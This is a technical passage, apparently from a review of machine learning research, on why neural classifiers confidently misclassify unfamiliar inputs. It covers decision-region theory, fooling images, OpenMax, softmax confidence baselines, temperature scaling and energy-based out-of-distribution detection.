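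In the body-weight example, a second hidden unit could lower the output for "dog" above 14 kg, and the 30 kg penguin would then get a low output for both classes. But hardly any dog in that training set weighs more than 14 kg, so adding this unit would barely change the training error.

The class regions are therefore open, meaning they extend without end in at least one direction. When Vasconcelos surrounded the classes with points that the network had to reject, the network formed closed regions, which have a boundary on every side. Bromley and Denker used negative examples in a similar way for handwritten digits in 1993.

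Softmax can't be the only cause of the problem, because these digit readers had ten separate sigmoid outputs instead. All ten outputs could have been near zero for a letter, and the margin rule would then have rejected it. But every training digit had a target of 1 for one output, so the network never had to learn to keep all ten low.

### When a perceptron can close its regions

It takes at least three straight lines to enclose an area in a plane and at least four flat surfaces to enclose a volume in three dimensions. In general, the minimum is one more than the number of dimensions, which for a network is the number of inputs. Gori and Scarselli (1998), in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, proved a corresponding limit for perceptrons with sigmoid units. If there are no more hidden units than inputs, the surfaces that separate the classes are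 always open, and the network can't model data that form typical clusters.

The reason is easiest to see for a network with one hidden layer that accepts an image as an "8" whenever the output for "8" exceeds a threshold. Some hidden units raise this output and others lower it. Suppose there are no more hidden units than inputs. If the units' weights are linearly independent, some change to the image increases the weighted sum of every unit that favours "8" and decreases that of every unit that counts against it, so continuing in this direction can only raise the output. If the weights aren't independent, some change to the image leaves all the weighted sums the same. In both cases, one can move any distance from an accepted "8" in that direction and the network will still accept the image.

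The network in the thesis was far below the limit, with 80 hidden units for 384 inputs. Its outputs depended on the image only through 80 weighted sums, so the image could change in at least 304 independent directions without affecting any output. This is true whatever the training data, so the random negative examples that Vasconcelos also tried, with uneven results, could not have closed the network's regions. Since pixels have a limited range, an open region extends to the edge of the set of possible images rather than to infinity.

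In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018), Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder proved that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected part of every class region is unbounded, no matter how many layers the network has. The result holds for ReLU networks and for any continuous activation function that always increases or always decreases. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) gives another proof of the ReLU case.

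Beise and colleagues tested whether narrow networks can form a closed region, using two classes of points, one on a sphere and the other on a larger sphere around it. A network has to enclose the inner sphere to classify every point correctly. They used 2, 3, 8 or 20 inputs and 1, 2 or 10 layers, and trained each design 100 times. Networks whose layers were only as wide as the input never classified all the test points correctly. Some networks that were one unit wider did, but others failed in all 100 attempts, so training may not find a closed region even when a network has enough units to form one.

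The same researchers found no such limit on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten letters, where networks much narrower than their input could classify every training image correctly. These datasets contain no examples from outside the classes being told apart, so a network can classify them perfectly even if its regions are open. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the regions are closed.

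A designer could use more hidden units than inputs and then check whether the regions had closed, but Gori and Scarselli proved that this check is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. They concluded that multilayer perceptrons are "definitely not adequate" where an application needs reliable rejection. For wide networks, this conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because a problem that is NP-hard in general can still be manageable for a particular network, and some wide networks do have closed regions. However, the designer has no known efficient way to confirm closure in general.

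Gori and Scarselli were especially concerned with verification, where a system decides whether an input belongs to one given class. In *Research*, a summary on a university web page, Scarselli gives banknotes and signatures as examples. Nobody could collect every image that doesn't show a 5-euro note, so training examples can't cover everything the system should reject.

For such tasks, Scarselli recommends an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a smaller hidden layer. It accepts an input if the reproduction is close enough. The regions it accepts are always bounded. With sigmoid hidden units, this is because the units' limited outputs limit what the network can reproduce, so an input far enough outside that range must have a large error.

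### The cost of radial units

Radial units form closed regions more directly, because each responds only to inputs near its centre. In Vasconcelos's two-dimensional experiments, the radial network accepted points around the training classes and rejected the rest.

For the letters, this required a much larger network. Vasconcelos tried 100, 500 and 1,000 radial units. Only the largest network, which had as many centres as training digits, recognised new digits about as well as the perceptron with 80 units. Not counting the constants added to each sum, the perceptron had 31,520 weights and the radial network had 394,000 centre coordinates and weights, about 12 times as many. Training the radial network was fast because, once the centres and widths were fixed, a single matrix calculation gave the output weights.

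The radial network also rejected more of the digits at every margin above zero. At 0.25 it rejected 18.3% of them, compared with 6.5% for the perceptron, and at 0.55 it rejected 44%. Many of these digits lay too far from any stored example to produce a strong response. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it costs to have a person read the rejected digits.

A radial network can even have an open region. Far from all the centres, every hidden unit gives an output near zero, so the network's outputs depend only on the constants in the final layer. Vasconcelos built a two-class example by hand in which these constants were 1.13 and −0.96. Passed through a sigmoid, they give outputs of 0.76 and 0.28, a lead of 0.48 for the first class. At a margin of 0.45, the network would therefore assign every distant point to that class. (Without such constants the scores all become equal far from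 the centres, a case covered by a theorem from 2019.)

Vasconcelos never saw this in the digit experiments. A designer can also easily detect it by setting all the hidden outputs to zero and checking whether any class responds strongly. If one does, the designer can add a cutoff on hidden activity, much like Kramer's.

Another network in the thesis, with only 80 hidden units, rejected letters about as well as the radial one. It computed weighted sums like a perceptron but replaced the sigmoid with a bell-shaped function, so each unit responded to inputs between two parallel hyperplanes instead of everything on one side of a single hyperplane. At a margin of 0.25 it recognised 86.7% of the digits and rejected 44% of the letters. The radial network recognised 85.7% of the digits when it rejected the same share of letters.

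This network had 80 weighted sums and 384 inputs, so its regions must also have been open, and closed regions can't explain its success with letters. Letters are made of the same kinds of strokes as digits, and in these images they were the same size, so they lie closer to the digits than most of the roughly 4 × 10¹¹⁵ possible black-and-white images of 384 pixels. Rejecting letters depends on how tightly the boundaries fit the digits, and a closed region can be much too large. Even the radial network, at the margin where it rejected 63% of the letters, read nearly 2,900 of them as digits.

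## Meaningless images that deep networks label with near certainty

Vasconcelos's digit readers learned from only 1,000 digits. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested whether larger networks trained on more data would be harder to mislead, and made the problem widely known in deep learning. They produced "fooling images", which look like static or abstract patterns to people but which deep networks labelled as a particular digit, animal or object, often with more than 99% confidence.

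The experiments used two convolutional networks. LeNet classified MNIST digits with an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, classified images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its top label was wrong for 42.6% of new photographs.

### Evolving an image

Most of the images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but not its weights. The algorithm stores one image for each class, the one with the highest probability for that class so far, and repeats three steps:

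1. Pick a stored image at random and alter it at random.
2. Run the altered image through the network.
3. For every class where it beats the stored image, put it in that image's place.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. The direct encoding has a separate number for each pixel, or three if the image is in colour. These numbers start as random noise, and each at first has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, so the resulting images look like television static.

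The indirect encoding uses a second, small network, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. Evolution changes this network instead of the pixels, so one mutation can alter the whole picture. A unit that computes a sine wave produces repetition, and one that computes a bell-shaped function produces symmetry. The encoding can produce recognisable pictures, since people had already used CPPNs to breed them by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images too.

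A third method, gradient ascent, does use the network's weights. It works much like the inversion of digit readers in 1989, but starts from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise. It produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. Blurring the image and shrinking its pixel values during the search made objects easier to recognise, but lowered the confidence somewhat.

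### Where the search succeeded and where it failed

On MNIST, images from both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%, so a confidence threshold that rejected half of these fooling images would also have rejected more than half of the correct answers.

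The direct encoding mostly failed on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was 21.59%, although it passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. It seems to have failed mainly because the search was too short. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and got a similar median, 25.89%, with 8,000 trials per class. With 50,000 trials per class, the median rose to 99.91%.

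CPPN images also scored lower for cats and dogs, which make up a large share of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the network might be less overfitted on these classes because it had seen so many examples of them. Another possible explanation is that softmax gives one breed of spaniel a high probability only if the logits for all the similar breeds are much lower.

Many of the CPPN images contain some feature of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements from such images often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The network can therefore be more confident in the label "remote control" when a picture has far too many buttons than when it has fewer. An image can have the features that separate a class from the other 999 without having the overall structure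 of the object.

Different networks share some of these features. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64% of the images evolved on one of them, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6%. For two copies of LeNet, the figures were 46% and 27%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on 21% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet and 17% of those evolved for AlexNet, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

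### Adding a class for fooling images

Training MNIST classifiers to recognize fooling images did not reliably make them less confident about new ones. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to MNIST as an eleventh class, trained a new LeNet and evolved new images to fool it. They added some of those to the class and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. Median confidence in the new fooling images fell to 73% and 76% for two of the networks but was above 97% for the others. It was 99.15% for the last network, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of its training set.

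On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 CPPN images lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class for these images was about seven times as large as an ordinary one, and retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that retraining worked better on ImageNet than on MNIST because CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from MNIST digits, which are also made of simple strokes.

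A further test supports this. The retrained AlexNet classified 70 recognisable CPPN pictures that people had bred, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had apparently learned to detect the style of CPPN images, whether or not they showed anything recognisable. That makes another CPPN search harder, but gives little reason to expect protection against static or photographs of unseen classes.

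### Random noise and the linear explanation

Like inversion, the search for fooling images proves that there are regions of input space where a network is confident, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary photograph of an animal that isn't among the network's classes would fall in one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used random noise instead of a search. They called inputs that a person would not assign to any of the trained classes "rubbish class examples", and generated 10,000 of them by drawing every pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier trained on MNIST gave any digit a probability above 50%.

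| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, softmax outputs | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network, separate sigmoid outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier, softmax outputs | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | 0% | none |

The confident regions are therefore common enough to find without a search. Replacing softmax with separate outputs helped, but the network still accepted most of the noise, as expected from the earlier digit readers. However, noise is a poor substitute for an unseen class. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, and about two thirds of the values in this noise fall outside that range, so no camera or scanner could produce such images.

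Goodfellow and colleagues attributed both rubbish class errors and adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions. Suppose a logit is simply a weighted sum of n pixels, and the average size of a weight is m. Moving every pixel by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the logit by

ε × m × n

For 784 pixels with ε and m both equal to 0.1, the logit increases by 7.84. In a two-class network, if the other logit stayed the same, this would raise the confidence from 50% to 99.96%. According to this explanation, adversarial examples work because small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the logit.

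With a rubbish input, the change doesn't have to be small, so the gap between the logits can become very large, as it did for the 30 kg penguin, a problem that radial units don't have. A gap of 3 gives 95.3% confidence, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%.

Many deep networks are made of linear pieces, although they are not linear overall. The network in the noise test used maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 steadily in one direction, the logits followed nearly straight segments and the predictions became more extreme. Linearity does not fully explain the results in the table, since the linear classifier made far fewer errors than the deep one.

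Later work challenged the explanation for adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two classes of images that a linear classifier separates without adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. Both objections concern small changes to real images, so they do not refute the argument about distant inputs, which the 2019 proof for ReLU networks made precise.

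Goodfellow and colleagues considered the evolutionary search "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. Noise alone rarely produces a chosen class. On MNIST, for example, nearly half of the deep network's errors on noise were "5" and none were "8". But on CIFAR-10, adding one gradient step to the noise produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. One gradient step could also fool a network they had trained to make no errors on noise.

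### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed a direct remedy called OpenMax, which replaces softmax in a trained network. OpenMax uses the whole pattern of logits. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, but a search for a fooling image usually raises the chosen logit without reproducing the rest of the pattern.

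To prepare OpenMax, one takes the training images of each class that the network classifies correctly and averages their logits, which gives a typical pattern for the class. One then measures how far each image's logits are from this average and fits a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. Extreme value theory recommends this kind of distribution for modelling the largest values in a sample. Its cumulative form is

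F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ)

where d is the distance and τ, λ and κ are fitted separately for each class. F is near 0 for a distance that is ordinary for the class and approaches 1 for one that is extreme.

For a new image, OpenMax adjusts the ten highest logits. The class in place i gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 − ((10 − i) / 10) × F(dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the distance from the image's logits to the average for that class. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the "1 −" in F, which would reward distance, but the text describes the rule given here.) OpenMax multiplies each logit by its weight and gives whatever it has removed to a new "unknown" class. It then applies softmax to all 1,001 scores. It rejects the image if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

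Suppose the leading logit is 20 and the other 999 are about zero. Softmax gives the leading class a probability of almost 100%. If F is 0.5, the weight is 0.55, so the leading class's score falls to 11 and the other 9 goes to "unknown". The leading class still has the highest probability, at 87%. If F is 0.6, the scores are 9.2 and 10.8, and "unknown" has the highest probability, at 82%.

In one example from Bendale and Boult, softmax gave an image made to fool the network a 100% probability of being a baseball, while OpenMax gave it zero. Both methods gave a real baseball 94%. A photograph of rocks, from a class the network had not been trained on, was also labelled "baseball", but with a probability of only 15% under softmax and 17% under OpenMax.

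The main test used AlexNet and 80,000 images: 50,000 validation photographs from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 photographs from 360 other classes, and 15,000 fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold (4.3 percentage points) and 9,847 more than AlexNet without any rejection (12.3 points). AlexNet alone was right on about 57% of the known photographs and could not reject the other images, so it scored about 36% on the whole test, compared with about 48% for OpenMax. On the F-measure, which balances missed answers against wrong ones, OpenMax scored 0.595, and an earlier open-set method applied to the same logits scored 0.407.

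OpenMax rejected fooling images much more reliably than unseen classes. It labelled a subway train, which was not among the 1,000 classes, as a streetcar with 64% probability, higher than softmax's 52%. It also rejected a photograph of a mushroom that softmax had classified correctly with 99.9% confidence. With the Weibull distribution fitted to more than 20 distances, OpenMax rejected more unfamiliar images but also too many familiar ones.

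### Matching the pattern

Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax accepts an input only within a limited distance of the known classes, but that distance is measured between logits, not images. They hoped that an image that reproduced the whole pattern of logits for a class would also look like that class to people.

Boult's own group soon found that OpenMax protects against images made to fool softmax, but not against images made to fool OpenMax. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) took two of the evolved fooling images and two images of random noise, all of which OpenMax rejected on GoogLeNet. They altered each image slightly to bring its logits closer to the average for a chosen class, and tried this for every available class. OpenMax accepted the altered image as the chosen class in 95% to 98% of attempts, about the same as softmax. The altered noise still looked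 like noise, with a similarity score of 0.999 out of 1 to the original. A cruder attack that pushed one logit up and all the others down succeeded in only 73% to 82% of attempts against OpenMax, compared with at least 99% against softmax.

OpenMax can also fail when no one is trying to fool it. Training shapes the logits to separate the known classes, but according to *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, it does nothing to make them retain other information that might reveal an unfamiliar input. If a subway train and a streetcar produce the same logits, OpenMax cannot separate them. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of all methods applied to an already trained network. In their tests, OpenMax did better with networks trained on negative examples, but most methods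 still tended to do poorly on classes absent from training. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) question whether special methods are needed, because an ordinary classifier with better training, using its largest logit as the score, beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

### The same test on newer networks

Besides AlexNet, Gupta and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also introduced a simpler search, SPOOF, which starts from a black image. It repeatedly sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random level, keeping the change only if the network gives the chosen class a higher probability. The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

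| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original length | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN, 50,000 trials per class | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct, original length | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct, 50,000 trials per class | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 trials per class | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The transformer is the newest of the three designs but was the easiest to fool with static. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with the older searches, but SPOOF brought it to 98.0% by changing only 1.25% of the image, which stayed almost entirely black.

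Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with 10,000 fooling images as an extra class. SPOOF needed more trials after retraining, but with up to 150,000 per class it again reached median confidence between 97% and 99.99%. Retraining clearly worked in only one case, the direct search on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. For CPPN images on AlexNet, the median fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, far less than in the 2014 experiment. The two results do not conflict, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, while the earlier researchers trained a whole new network.

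One can also destroy the content of a recognisable picture without changing the network's answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports this for ImageNet photographs and ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. The study used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, as a rough substitute for human viewers. After the largest alterations, ResNet-152 still scored 100%, but CLIP recognised only 33% of the images, compared with 10% expected from guessing. With random noise of the same strength, CLIP recognised 61%.

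## Ranking unfamiliar inputs by softmax confidence

Fooling images and noise show that high confidence doesn't prove an input is familiar. Confidence could still be useful if it were usually slightly lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this by giving ordinary trained classifiers inputs from other sources and scoring each input by its largest softmax probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Researchers still compare new detectors with this score, which they call the maximum softmax probability or the softmax baseline.

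### Too high, but usually lower

The classifiers process images, text and recorded speech. The table gives some of the results. Mean confidence is calculated over the unfamiliar inputs only, and AUROC compares them with test data from the familiar source.

| Trained on | Shown | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | Characters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
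| MNIST digits | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 93% | 61% |
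| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The MNIST network's softmax probabilities were far too high for unfamiliar inputs. On average, it was 91% confident that an image of Gaussian noise was a particular digit, and slightly more confident about printed characters. Its average confidence in the real digits it misread was only 86%. Yet a randomly chosen test digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that a softmax probability is misleading on its own but often good enough for detecting unfamiliar inputs when compared with the probabilities of familiar ones.

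Some rows in the table test unfamiliar kinds of text rather than unseen classes. A product review is still positive or negative, and a word in a blog post still has a part of speech, so the correct label was one the network could output. Blog posts are also close in style to newspaper text, and the score was barely better than chance on them. The newsgroup test, by contrast, left subjects out of training, and its AUROC of 75% is the second lowest in the table. Two similar tests on Reuters news stories gave 92% and 95%.

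Speech experiments suggest that softmax confidence falls when an input makes the classes harder to tell apart, so it can miss unfamiliar inputs that don't have this effect. Background noise from streets, trains and restaurants more than doubled one speech recogniser's errors, and confidence separated noisy recordings from clean ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 98% to 100%. A second network, with a different design, handled the noise much better, misclassifying 29.7% of the test frames (short slices of sound) and 30.4% of the distorted ones. However, its AUROC averaged only 80%, including a test on Chinese speech, and was 68% for restaurant noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised the average to 97% by adding a module that reconstructed the input and was trained on artificially distorted recordings.

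### From a ranking to a threshold

Softmax confidence can be a poor estimate of probability and still rank inputs well, as an invented example shows. A digit classifier is given five digits, five noise images and five letters.

| Input | Confidence (%) | Mean | AUROC | Accepted at 90% | Accepted at 99.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.99, 99.98, 99.9, 99.7, 95 | 99% | | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
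| Noise | 99.5, 97, 93, 88.5, 77 | 91% | 92% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Letters | 99.95, 99.8, 98, 91, 71 | 92% | 76% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The classifier has a mean confidence of 91% on the noise images, although none of them shows a digit. But in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one digit and one noise image, it is more confident about the digit, because its confidence on most digits is even closer to 100%.

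To use the ranking, a designer has to pick a threshold. The cost rule for cheques, which rejects anything below 90%, accepts most of the noise and most of the letters. A threshold of 99.6% rejects all the noise but also rejects one digit. A designer who has only digits can measure how many of them each threshold would reject, but not how many unfamiliar inputs it would accept. Testing on noise helps little, because the threshold that rejects all the noise still accepts two letters.

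The same thing happens with real images. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Liu, Owens and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and set a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar test images passed. The average AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets was 90.9%, but 51% of the unfamiliar images also passed the threshold. That share ranged from 31% for one collection of scenes to 59% for another.

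### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident even on familiar data. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 16.5%.

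Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, in networks that used batch normalization (a common way of stabilising training), and in those with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these choices caused the poor calibration, but they proposed a mechanism. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, this made the network's probabilities on test images worse, as measured by cross-entropy, while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

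The remedy that worked best on images was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T))

One chooses the temperature T after training, by minimizing cross-entropy on held-out examples. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2, the logits 6 and 1 become 3 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 99.3% to 92.4%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers don't change. Adjusting this one number cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet.

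The method assumes that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. In the cat-and-dog example, T depends only on the logits for images of cats and dogs. Two networks that produce the same logits for all of those images get the same T and the same calibration error, however much they differ on penguins. Confidence for the penguin whose logits are 6 and 1 also drops to 92.4%, still above the 90% threshold.

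With two classes, temperature scaling can't improve the ranking, because dividing every gap between the logits by T leaves the gaps in the same order. The AUROC is therefore unchanged. With more classes, the order can change. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that combines a temperature with small changes to the input, and reported that it beat the softmax baseline by a large margin.

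### Calibration on changed data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well classifiers stay calibrated when the data change. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as by blurring, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low for mild distortions. The error rose considerably as the distortions grew stronger, although it generally stayed below that of the unscaled network. In a test on advertising data, they replaced some features with random values, and scaling made the predicted probabilities worse.

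In these tests, every input still belonged to one of the classes the network was trained on. Ovadia and colleagues also tested inputs that belonged to none of them, and examined only the confidence. Networks trained on MNIST gave high confidence to printed characters under most methods, including temperature scaling. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, temperature scaling spread the probabilities more evenly than any other method tested. But a high temperature also spreads the probabilities for familiar photographs, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Averaging several separately trained networks did best in most of the experiments.

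### Using the size of the logits

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which might help detect unfamiliar inputs. The simplest way to use it is to score each input by its largest logit. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them similar. With such a classifier, a familiar photograph of a spaniel may get low softmax confidence only because the probability is split among similar breeds.

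Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives an image of a spaniel a logit of 12 for each of three breeds and 0 for every other class. Its softmax confidence is 33%. If an image of an unfamiliar object gets a logit of 10 for one class and 0 for the rest, the confidence is 96%. Ranking the images by softmax confidence therefore makes the unfamiliar object look more familiar than the spaniel, while ranking them by their largest logit puts the spaniel first.

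Ranking inputs by the largest logit instead of softmax confidence barely changed the average AUROC on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct (90.2%, compared with 90.1% for softmax). For a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. The unfamiliar inputs in the Places365 test were three kinds of synthetic image, photographs of textures, and scenes of kinds not among the 365.

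The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses all the logits. In its basic form, it is

E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Low energy counts as familiar. The logits 6 and 1 have an energy of about −6, and −94 and −99 have an energy of about 94. Softmax gives both pairs 99.3%, but their energies are 100 apart. The negative energy is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes, so the two scores often behave alike. They are related to confidence by

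log(confidence) = largest logit + E

For an unfamiliar input, the largest logit tends to be lower and the energy higher, so the two changes partly cancel in the softmax confidence. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.2 and 7.1.

Using the energy score instead of softmax confidence reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that passed the CIFAR-10 threshold from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only one percentage point, to 91.9%, and it fell for textures and house numbers.

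### What the training loss leaves open

Cross-entropy doesn't force energy to match the density of the data, because adding the same constant to every logit for an input changes the energy but not the loss. Liu and colleagues describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which would make it a density model without extra training, but that density is defined by the logits themselves.

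The body-weight classifier shows how much this can matter. For an animal weighing w kilograms, the log-odds of "dog" are w − 6. Consider two networks that produce these log-odds in different ways:

- Network A has logits of (w − 6)/2 for "dog" and −(w − 6)/2 for "cat".
- Network B has logits of −(w − 8)²/8 for "dog" and −(w − 4)²/8 for "cat".

The gap between the logits is w − 6 in both networks, so the two give identical probabilities for every animal weight and have the same loss on any training set. In network A, negative energy is 1.1 for an 8 kg dog and 12 for the 30 kg penguin, so energy ranks the penguin as far more familiar than an average dog. In network B, the values are 0.1 for the dog and −60.5 for the penguin. Network B's negative energy is the logarithm of the true density of cats and dogs, up to a constant, so it correctly ranks the penguin as far less familiar, but the loss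 does not favour B over A.

Networks built from linear pieces behave more like A far from the training data, where their logits can grow without limit (the setting of the 2019 proof). An attacker can also search for images with large logits. Logit size also helps little with unseen classes that resemble the known ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the Places365 network on scenes of 69 other kinds, the AUROC was 61% with softmax and 64% with the largest logit. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar scenes passed, 88% of the new scenes passed with softmax and 89% with the largest logit.

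### Whether softmax confidence measures familiarity

Researchers disagree about whether softmax confidence is informative about unfamiliar inputs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* collects sceptical statements, including one from 2021 in which Mukhoti and colleagues call softmax entropy "inherently inappropriate" for capturing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. It also cites a 2020 doctoral thesis in which Pearce writes that standard networks have no built-in mechanism for becoming less certain about data unlike their training data.

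Many of these statements come from a list that Pearce helped compile a year later, in a paper more favourable to softmax confidence. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs much better than chance. The AUROC ranged from 75% to 99% across datasets and network designs, and methods built to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points.

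Pearce and colleagues offered two explanations, the first of which is how the classes are arranged in the last layer. The network multiplies its final activations by a set of weights for each class, and training tends to point these sets in evenly spread directions. This leaves a large region between the classes where confidence is low. To test how much this arrangement matters, they trained small networks on three MNIST digits, fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy on the digits, but only the evenly spread weights and weights the network was free to learn gave a high AUROC.

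The other explanation is that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image usually has few of these features, or has them in unusual combinations, so the final activations tend to be weaker. Weaker activations act like a higher temperature. If they are half as strong, and the last layer adds no constants, every logit halves too, and a confidence of 99.3% falls to 92.4%, just as it does with T = 2. This also helps explain why the largest logit and energy work as well as they do. However, the training loss does not require activations to be weaker on unfamiliar images.

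These explanations describe tendencies, and Pearce and colleagues tested them on ordinary image collections, not on images made to fool a network. The filtering doesn't apply to an input with a single measurement, such as body weight. A standard classifier is therefore not guaranteed to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, as the sceptics say. But the AUROC values are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that its confidence carries no information about them.

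Overlap caused more of softmax's failures on these benchmarks than confident extrapolation did. Overlap means that unfamiliar images produce the same final activations as familiar ones, so no score computed from those activations alone can separate them. Networks first trained on other data had less overlap. But a softmax detector also misses some images that don't overlap. At a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass, it rejects only images with lower confidence than nearly all the training data. A density model of the activations can instead reject anything outside the clusters formed by the known classes.

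*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) extends the criticism beyond softmax, arguing that the standard kinds of detector do not measure whether an input is out-of-distribution. A digit classifier's softmax confidence, for example, can be low for a badly written 4 that could also be a 9, and high for a letter that looks like a 4.

### The baseline against newer detectors

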